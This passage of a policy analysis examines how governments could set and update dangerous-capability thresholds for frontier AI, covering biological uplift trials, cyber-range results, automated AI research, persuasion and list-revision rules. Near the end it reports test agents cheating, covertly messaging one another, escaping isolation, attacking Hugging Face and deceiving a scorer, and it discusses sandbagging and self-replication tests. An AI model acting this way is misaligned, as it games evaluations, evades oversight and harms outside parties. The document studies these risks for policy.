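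The following calculation uses invented numbers to set a limit on how much a model may help novices make a known biological agent. Suppose novices make two attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success causes $100 billion of damage. The expected harm without the model is $200 million a year. If the government will tolerate another $500 million a year, the total may rise to $700 million. The model may therefore raise the chance of success per attempt to at most 0.35%, or 3.5 times the original chance. If 10% of novices complete a safe laboratory task without AI, and the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the success rate on that task, then at most 35% may complete it with the model's help.

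All of these inputs are uncertain. If the model also led more people to try, raising the number of attempts from two a year to four, the line would fall to 17.5%. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and want tolerable risk to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not dictate it. Even so, the government must state which assumption justifies its line to do this calculation, and critics can then challenge that assumption.

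### Setting an alarm below the line

If safeguards take months to build, the warning level should be set below the threshold at which they are needed. Suppose the threshold is a 35% success rate, the success rate rises by four points every three months, and the safeguards take six months to build. The warning level should then be at least eight points lower, at 27% or below. If better prompting would probably have added another five points to the test result, the warning level should be 22%. This margin accounts for delay and imperfect elicitation, while the confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test result, so using both does not count the same uncertainty twice.

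Testers can also watch for precursory capabilities, which Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines as smaller components that a model needs before it can acquire a more dangerous capability. For a whole network intrusion, these might include exploiting a known flaw and moving from one computer to the next. Apollo Research arranges them by how close they are to the unacceptable capability, and wants developers to report each one to a government institute as soon as they discover it, before release.

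Pistillo would go further and make precursory capabilities trigger a developer's safety commitments. These capabilities are more specific than most current thresholds, so outsiders could more easily check whether a model has them. Pistillo considers the objections that nobody understands AI well enough to draw up a reliable list and that an official international standard typically takes about three years. In response, Pistillo proposes starting with the components that experts already agree on, through an industry body, and leaving the formal standard for later.

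A harder problem is whether the warning will come in time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability and must appear well before it. Neither is certain, since the two abilities may result from the same underlying improvement and arrive together. Even if there is a gap between them, it helps only if testing is frequent enough. If the dangerous ability follows its precursor by four months and testing takes place every six, testers may well find both at once.

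Finding a precursor is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than a high score on the main test, because a model may have one necessary component and lack the rest. It should lead to closer testing and early work on safeguards, but should not by itself delay a release.

### A definition that testers can use

All these choices fit into one sentence:

> A model shows a marked increase in [capability area] if [people or the model itself], under [conditions], succeed at [task] at least [amount] more often than [baseline], judged by [the best estimate, lower bound or upper bound]. If so, [someone] must [action].

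For novices and known biological agents, it might read:

To measure how much a model helps novices make a known biological agent, testers compare how often two groups complete a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty. One group consists of untrained people using the model with its safeguards switched off, and the other has the internet but no AI. The model shows a marked increase if the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for its users' advantage in completion rate is at least 12 percentage points. The developer must then withhold the model until independent testers have confirmed that its safeguards block such help.

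The 12-point threshold is the gap between the 10% baseline and the 22% alarm level. If the model truly had no effect, the developer would need about 98 people in each group for an 80% chance of clearing it. If the model truly added four points, that number would rise to about 258. The threshold also has to change with the baseline. If only 2% of people succeeded without AI, a 12-point rise would make success seven times as likely, which is twice the limit set by the harm calculation.

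## What testing has shown in four areas

Cyber tests have so far given the clearest results. Biology tests have also changed how companies release models, although their results conflict more. In AI research and persuasion, researchers have many measurements but little agreement about which should trigger action.

### Biology

Most thresholds for biology concern novices. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help such people make and use CBRN weapons. Neither threshold puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly".

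Anthropic had to apply its threshold that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with access only to the internet and others also with access to the model with its safeguards removed. According to the model's system card, the plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, or 2.5 times as high. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold, though it had not shown this, so it released the model under stricter safeguards named AI Safety Level 3. These included better protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with CBRN weapons. This trial could never have met a threshold set at a fivefold rise, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the baseline.

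Other studies of written work, including AISI's virus-protocol study, have also found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices spent up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks, and those with AI did better than experts on several tests. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect.

| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
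| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | Wrote a plan | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without |
| AISI | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol with AI |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Did biology tasks on a computer | Up to about four times the performance with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Carried out laboratory procedures | 5.2% completed the sequence with AI, 6.6% without |

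The laboratory trial was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory work by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people using it (25%) would have succeeded, but only four did. Much of the advantage on paper was therefore probably lost between the protocol and the finished work.

One reason may be that participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which gave people without AI a good chance to find workable instructions online. Suppose that by the end 90% of them had a workable protocol, compared with 95% of those using AI, and that one in ten people with a workable protocol could carry it out. Then 9% of people without AI and 9.5% of those with it would succeed, even if AI had produced the protocol weeks earlier.

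Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models made mistakes as well. On a task that required choosing DNA fragments and materials, people using AI submitted their first requests sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right things. AISI had found a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could look up DNA sequences but struggled to assemble them into a complete design.

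AI did seem to help with parts of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people using AI succeeded than of those working without it. The people using AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, someone with more than eight weeks might turn faster progress into a finished product, and threat models involving a patient attacker should account for this.

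It is less clear whether using AI more helps. AISI reports that novices in its laboratory studies who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for the task of growing cells. Neither finding shows whether using AI more improves the odds of success, because people who use it more may also be more determined.

These results are weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help a novice in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, when AISI had only just seen the first models outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, the kind of help a beginner needs when an experiment fails. Newer models may be much more useful, but written tests can't measure how much, since models already beat experts on many of them. Until someone repeats the trial, Anthropic's cautious reading of Claude Opus 4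 is the better precedent.

### Cybersecurity

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. Testers can check this fairly easily because they can build the target themselves.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber capabilities with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that was deliberately built with a way in. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

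The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. So AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on that test could easily be luck. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three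 of ten attempts.

Models that anyone can download performed worse. In a government test described by TechInformed, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The testing agencies still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had been given access to their networks. Safeguards on the American models therefore give such companies only limited protection.

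AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security and no planted route in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every run that finished.

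| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so the success rate on this range went from zero to 100% within months. Success rates on the range can no longer improve, but the two Astra models still differ in time and cost. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

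How the models got in may matter more than how quickly they did it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes AISI's finding that the models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. The finding is directly relevant to OpenAI's threshold, which uses the word "novel", because a model that only repeated known techniques would not meet it.

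Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public can do with the released model. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks, although a small network also offers fewer ways in. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

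The setup error weakens the evidence that the models can carry out an attack from beginning to end, because getting the first foothold is part of an attack. AISI still concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, and it regards them as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Even if the models were poor at getting in from outside, a criminal could buy stolen access and use a model to carry out the rest of the attack.

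The security company Irregular found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite. Judged by Zero Energy alone, Astra would seem to have gone from incapable to extremely capable, whereas its success rate on the Hard challenges roughly doubled. A rule based on marked increases would have applied in either case, but a rule that required success at the highest grade would not.

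OpenAI had tightened its security and rated Astra Critical well before AISI published. According to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra then became the first model OpenAI released at that level. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with tighter limits on risky cyber help. Only approved security users get a more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors their use of it. AISI had tested an early version between 10 and 13 November, but the public saw the results two weeks after the launch.

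The threshold worked in an important respect, because the company took precautions before it had proof and later evidence supported that decision. But Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a much more capable successor would have no higher threshold to reach.

That problem is pressing because models' cyber capabilities are improving quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models improved faster than that too. Over a year, task length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A developer that planned its safeguards around the first estimate would have been unprepared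 within months.

### AI research and self-replication

To see how close models are to self-replication, AISI breaks it into smaller tasks, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power from a cloud provider. In early 2023 the best model succeeded at less than 5% of them. By the summer of 2025 two models succeeded at more than 60%.

That doesn't mean models had a 60% chance of replicating. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, which a model would have to complete in sequence without anyone noticing. Models were much better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at the later stages of installing a copy and keeping it running. If a hypothetical model succeeded 90% of the time at each of two early stages, 40% at the third and 20% at the fourth, its average would be 60%, but its chance of getting through all four would be only about 6% (0.9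 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2). A threshold for self-replication should therefore apply to the whole sequence, with the separate scores serving as a warning.

AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, but its findings cover models released up to October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in.

AISI also looked for deliberate underperformance. Models could underperform when told to, and AISI had not detected any doing it unprompted. However, its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing complex work with tools than on small models. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these look much like deliberate ones. The fact that AISI found no unprompted cases is therefore less reassuring for the most capable models.

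Companies have defined their thresholds for automated AI research differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it is as useful as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level can apply if progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI development.

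A threshold that requires full automation could miss a model that transforms research without fully automating anyone's job. If AI did 90% of a research team's work almost instantly and people still did the other 10%, the team could in principle finish ten times as many projects, although limited computing power would probably slow it down. A threshold for the pace of progress avoids this problem, but it can be confirmed only after the acceleration has begun. At five times the 2024 pace, a company that waited four months for confirmation would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

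In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company measured what AI agents do in its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates for tasks that researchers handed over and agents finished without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
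| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Real work is a more natural test than invented tasks, but the researchers choose what to hand over to the agents, and their choices changed during the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If half of the tasks were of each kind, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to hand over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. This effect may account for some of the rise in OpenAI's estimates, so the estimates alone don't show that the agents became twice as capable.

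A survey of 101 people comes closer to the wording of OpenAI's High level. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This would make six people with agents worth ten without, so the agents would add about two-thirds of a colleague per person. That looks close to an assistant for every researcher. However, a hypothetical answer is a poor basis for a safety decision, and respondents may have been thinking of colleagues more or less skilled than the engineer described in the threshold.

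Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could change if Claude rates the work more or less generously.

The best outside estimate comes from METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Even 2.8 times is well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level, but the comparison is rough because the companies and baselines differ. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative,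 so other researchers can't fully check the estimate.

To regulate automated research, a government would have to choose one of these measures and require every developer to calculate it the same way. The pace of progress is the best main threshold because it is closest to the reason for worrying about automated research. The share of tasks completed unaided could trigger closer inspection, if developers keep a fixed set of tasks alongside the changing mix of real ones.

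### Persuasion

Researchers can measure changes of opinion quite precisely with randomised experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports such experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both gains were larger than those from using a bigger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

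If extra training matters more than model size, a developer that tests only its standard version before release may greatly underestimate how persuasive a political campaign could make it. Testers would have to train a version specifically to persuade, much as cyber testers switch off safeguards. Because some of the gain in persuasiveness comes from making more claims that may be false, a model could also become more dangerous as its answers became less reliable. Most tests of ability would record that loss of reliability as a decline.

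*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments run during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around ten points. These conversations changed opinions more than television-style political advertisements usually do, but participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, which ordinary voters might not do.

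Such results are hard to turn into a threshold because the effect on an election depends heavily on how many people talk to the model. Suppose a country has ten million voters, and a model changes the votes of 4% of those who talk to it. It would change 4,000 votes if 1% of voters talked to it and 200,000 if half did, though its ability is the same in both cases. An opposing campaign might also use a model, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

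Thresholds for persuasion have relied on comparisons or general descriptions. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as only just reaching Medium for persuasion under its first framework, a level that did not prevent release. The model was not more persuasive than professional writers overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. Google DeepMind's current threshold doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs and behaviour counts as substantial.

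Comparing a model's persuasiveness with that of professional writers is simple, but it doesn't account for the model's ability to hold a million conversations at once. Karnofsky's proposal to measure persuasion per dollar would account for this, but testers would have to estimate the cost of getting people to talk to the model, which could easily exceed the cost of running it. For now, a government could reasonably require developers to measure persuasion with a fixed method and publish the results, but it would have little basis for blocking a release at a particular score.

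### How the four areas compare

| Area | Ease of measurement | Speed of change | Distance between test and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Easy on paper, slow and expensive in a laboratory | Fast on paper, unclear in a laboratory since mid-2025 | Long, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and secrecy |
| Cybersecurity | Easy, because a program can check whether an attack worked | Very fast, from a weakly defended network in April to a hardened one in November | Short, though the ranges have lacked live defenders |
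| AI research | Developers have detailed records, but outsiders see few of them | Fast, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months | Short for the pace of research, long for any harm that results |
| Persuasion | Easy for opinions, hard for votes | Depends on training and prompting as well as on new models | Long, because the effect depends on reach and on rival campaigns |

Cyber thresholds have been easier to apply, partly because testers can gather the evidence more easily. A single successful attack on a hardened network proves that a model can carry one out, and a dozen runs are enough to show that it does so reliably. Biology thresholds concern how much a model helps people on average, which takes hundreds of participants to measure. Persuasion thresholds have the same difficulty, and testers must also account for how many people a model can reach. AI research thresholds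 concern the pace of progress, which testers can observe only over months.

A government's response to a test result should also depend on how close the test is to real harm. If a model succeeds on a realistic cyber range, little besides defenders and the model's safeguards would prevent a real attack, so strict conditions on release are justified immediately. If a model scores high on a written biology test, an attacker using it would still face many obstacles, but the possible harm is so great that temporary safeguards are worthwhile while testers find out whether the model's help works in a laboratory. For AI research, limits on release would come too late because the developer uses the model internally first. Any required safeguards would have to apply from the day the developer's researchers start using it.

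## How a fixed list can be kept current

Models can become too capable for a test to be useful, as both Astra models did with Zero Energy, while the danger the test measures remains. A list's maintainers therefore have to separately revise the capability areas, the tests within each area, and the thresholds that lead to action.

### What goes out of date, and how fast

| Part of the list | Lifetime so far | Reasons to change it | What to do |
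|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Often months | Models score near the maximum, questions leak, or testers find better ways to elicit answers | Replace it with a harder or fresh one |
| Threshold | One to two years | A model reaches the top level, or society's defences get better or worse | Add a level or recalculate the old one |
| Area | Several years | Someone sets out a new threat model, or an incident fits no existing entry | Add, split, merge or remove an area |

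Testers can't directly compare scores on a new test with scores on the one it replaces, so they should run both tests on the same few models before they retire the old one. Otherwise they can't say whether the next model shows a marked increase in capability over earlier models.

Thresholds depend partly on conditions outside the model. In the hypothetical calculation for novices and biological agents, expected harm stayed within the limit if at most 35% of novices could complete the laboratory task. If better screening of DNA orders stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the threshold could rise to 70%. If attackers then found a way around the screening, it would have to return to 35%.

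When every new model gets full marks on a biology test, the area needs a harder test, because full marks are evidence that models have knowledge an attacker could use. A developer may argue that the area no longer needs testing, but dropping it would be a mistake. Raising the threshold would also be a mistake unless something had made the same ability less dangerous.

### How current rules and proposals handle revision

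AI rules differ in who may revise a list and when. The table compares the EU Code, as set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, with California's SB 53, Anthropic's proposal and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| Rules | Who can change the areas | Regular reviews | Earlier updates |
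|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Changing the four specified risks means revising the Code, but developers must also look for others | Developers assess their frameworks every 12 months and usually update reports on their most capable models every six | After serious incidents, near misses, or material changes in a model or its use |
| SB 53 | The legislature | Developers review their frameworks every year | Developers publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
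| Anthropic | Not specified | Developers publish risk reports every six months, and an agency reviews each year which developers the law covers | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| ARI | A regulator may add areas but not summarily remove them | The regulator updates standards on a fixed cycle, and developers report on automated AI research every quarter | Developers report material changes in that automation within four business days |

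The EU Code gives developers the broadest duty to look for new dangers. They start from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must take account of past incidents and of relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel, so officials can draw attention to a new danger before anyone amends the Code. But each developer decides what its own search has found, and may prefer not to identify a new danger.

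The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and asked for a unit to do it.

The Code is better at keeping thresholds current. For each of the four specified risks, a developer must define at least one level that its model has not reached. If a model had reached the developer's top cyber level, the developer would have to define a higher one. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

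Anthropic expects that its four risk categories may need adjusting, but its proposal doesn't require anyone to review them. The annual review covers only the criteria for which developers the law covers, such as revenue and the computing power used in training. An agency could update its guidance through rulemaking, which might be enough to add new tests but not a fifth category. Adding the four categories to the annual review would fix this.

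ARI would write five areas into the statute: CBRN weapons and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy. This would make it hard to drop an area quietly, but developers might have to keep testing an obsolete one until Congress acted or the law expired after nine years. ARI asks for quarterly reports only on automated AI research because that research could speed up progress in every other area and make the regulator's standards outdated. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and how much of the output people check.

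A yearly review is probably frequent enough for areas but too infrequent for tests. If the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled in length every 4.7 months, they would be about 2.4 times as long after six months and about 34 times as long after two years. Testers should check at every major release whether their tests are still hard enough. Thresholds need a review at least every six months, and sooner if a model reaches the top level.

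### Lessons from the select agents list

The American select agents list covers pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Laboratories must register with the government to possess, use or transfer anything on it. For agents that threaten people, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to consider how an agent affects health, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary may add other criteria and must consult scientific experts. The secretary must also review the list every two years, or more often as needed.

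Because the criteria include treatments and vaccines, better defences can justify removing an agent from the list. An AI list could do the same for defences such as DNA screening or faster software repairs. The EU Code partly does this by counting the balance between attack and defence as a source of risk.

The two-year rule has not prevented long delays. In March 2020, the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) asked for comments on removing seven agents. It proposed removing five in January 2024 and removed five that December in its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). APHIS notes that it began the review within two years of finishing the previous one, but the review then took almost five years. Known pathogens change fairly little in that time, but OpenAI went from GPT-2 to o1 in the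 same period. An AI list needs a deadline for finishing each review as well as for starting it.

APHIS's published reasons are a better example to follow. The agency agreed that African horse sickness is life-threatening to horses but removed the virus from its list because it is hard to spread deliberately and vaccines exist abroad. One commenter objected that the United States had no vaccine available and that obtaining the right one could take months. APHIS published this objection with its answer, which cited the government's emergency response plans, so readers can judge whether the answer is adequate.

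Some protections remain after an agent is removed from the list. APHIS also removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, but outbreaks in livestock must still be reported, and the recommended laboratory precautions have not changed. Similarly, a government could stop requiring expensive tests for an AI danger but still require developers to report incidents.

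Additions to the list can also be made quickly. The CDC (2021), the American public health agency, added laboratory-made viruses that combine the COVID-19 virus with genetic material that helps make the original SARS virus harmful. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the agency took comments afterwards. Laboratories had one month to report that they held such viruses and three months to register. The CDC published its final rule in March 2023, more than 15 months later. Under the ordinary process, the viruses would have stayed off the list until then.

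### Rules for entry and exit

An AI list could borrow much of this procedure. Anyone could propose an area by submitting a threat model, and the agency would have to accept the proposal, reject it or put it on the watch list by a fixed date. The agency would then have to decide again on each watch-list entry by a set deadline, perhaps six months later. Without deadlines, it could use the watch list to postpone difficult decisions indefinitely.

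An area would move to the main list once its threat model met the criteria for severity and plausibility and at least one model showed signs of the ability in a screening test. If the harm could be sudden and irreversible, the agency could add the area before any model showed those signs. The agency should not have to wait for a perfect test, because developers could start with expert red-teaming while someone built a better test.

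Removing an area from the list should be harder than adding one, and whoever proposes it should bear the burden of proof. Any of three reasons would justify removal: the threat model was wrong, society now has a defence that works, or another area on the list reliably covers the same danger. The fact that many models already have the ability, or that testing is expensive, would not. The agency would publish its reasons and continue a cheap screening test for at least two years, so that it could restore the area if the reasons turned out to be wrong.

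In an emergency, the agency could add an area immediately and take comments afterwards. The addition might expire after six months unless the agency confirmed it, so that a temporary entry couldn't go as long without a final decision as the CDC's did. At first, adding an area should only require developers to test and report. Stopping a developer's work is a much stronger power and needs stricter limits. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to halt development or release would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

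If areas are easy to add and hard to remove, the list will tend to grow. A strict maximum of 15 areas would force the agency to make room for each new one, but the agency might do so by merging two areas that need separate tests. Limiting the number of deep tests for each model would be better. In the earlier example with 100 evaluator-weeks, a thirteenth area would add only two weeks of screening.

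### Training to the list and lobbying to shorten it

Once developers know which areas are on the list, they can train their models to do badly on the tests. If this training removes a model's knowledge of how to make a biological agent, the model is safer, whatever the developer's motive. But the training might only make the model fail on tasks that look like the published examples. Testers can guard against this by publishing the names of the areas but keeping the tasks secret, changing the tasks' format, and checking whether a little extra training restores the ability.

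A developer might also neglect every danger that is not on the fixed list. Random checks would make that riskier. Suppose the watch list has ten areas and testers choose two at random for each release. A developer that had neglected one of the ten would have a 20% chance of being tested on it at any one release, and about a 59% chance of being tested on it at least once over four releases (1 − 0.8⁴).

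When a government considers shortening a list, people burdened by the rules are much more likely to comment than people who might one day benefit from them. For example, APHIS received 44 comments in favour of removing all three species of *Brucella* from the select agents list, another 11 in favour of removing one of them, and two against removing one or more. The supporters included researchers and livestock groups, who had to live with the rules or wanted better vaccines. Their main argument was reasonable, and APHIS agreed that the rules burdened research.

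The imbalance could be worse with an AI list, because a handful of rich companies would bear most of the cost. An agency should judge comments by their reasons instead of counting them, and could pay independent experts to make the best case for keeping each area proposed for removal. It can still consider the burden of listing an area. Since 2018, the law on agricultural agents has required officials to consider whether listing one would harm research into solutions, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving it off. The agency could apply the same demanding comparison to an AI list, and try a cheaper test before removing an area.

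### The Hugging Face incident

Even a well-protected list can miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and combinations of dangers that people have considered only separately. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such a combination.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find software flaws and build working attacks on them. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, with some safeguards switched off. Many copies of the models worked at once as agents, each on its own task. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible.

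*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a service meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

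Agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' login details. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know which model was behind it when it announced the attack.

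OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI for six days, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This difference affects which test to add, because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

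A good list would have covered several parts of this incident, including finding flaws, carrying out an intrusion and escaping a secure environment. But such tests usually measure whether a model can do something when told to, and nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The danger came from hacking skill combined with persistence, a tendency to cheat, and unauthorised cooperation. The EU Code had already named collusion between models as a possible source of risk.

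Testing every combination separately would be impractical. Pairing the Code's ten propensities with the 12 areas in the illustrative list would give 120 combinations, before counting larger groups. But a list can include a combination that has proved dangerous. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the COVID-19 virus is not a select agent, but some of its combinations with the original SARS virus are. After July 2026, a government could reasonably add an area for models that attack systems outside their assigned task.

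### Finding dangers outside the list

The EU Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model to find unexpected behaviour. In the earlier example, reserving ten of the 100 evaluator-weeks for this would cut each of the four deep tests from 19 weeks to 16.5 and raise the expected number of listed dangers missed from 0.84 to about 0.91. Reserving the time would be worthwhile if exploration had even a one-in-ten chance of finding an equally serious danger outside the list. Finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because exploration has no clear point at which it is complete.

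Tests of whole scenarios are better at finding combinations of capabilities. Testers could put hundreds of agents in a sealed copy of a company's network, give some of them impossible tasks, and watch whether they stay within their instructions. This would reveal some interactions that nobody had listed as pairs. It would still miss anything the scenario left out, and models might behave better if they recognised the test.

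OpenAI has since built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the models had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. That is encouraging for customers, but the research model caused most of the damage inside OpenAI without those protections. A test list that applies only before release would not have covered that model. Scenario tests should therefore include the settings that a developer's own researchers use.

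Developers also need to retest models after release. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, so giving a released model more computing power may change how it behaves as well as what it can do. Under the EU Code, a material change of this kind is a reason to reassess the model, and a developer that makes the change deliberately must finish the assessment before offering the new version. Retesting can't help with downloaded models that users change themselves.

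Incident reports reveal combinations that testers did not think of, but they come too late when the harm is sudden and irreversible. They are most useful if they include near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, two months before the break-in, METR published 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

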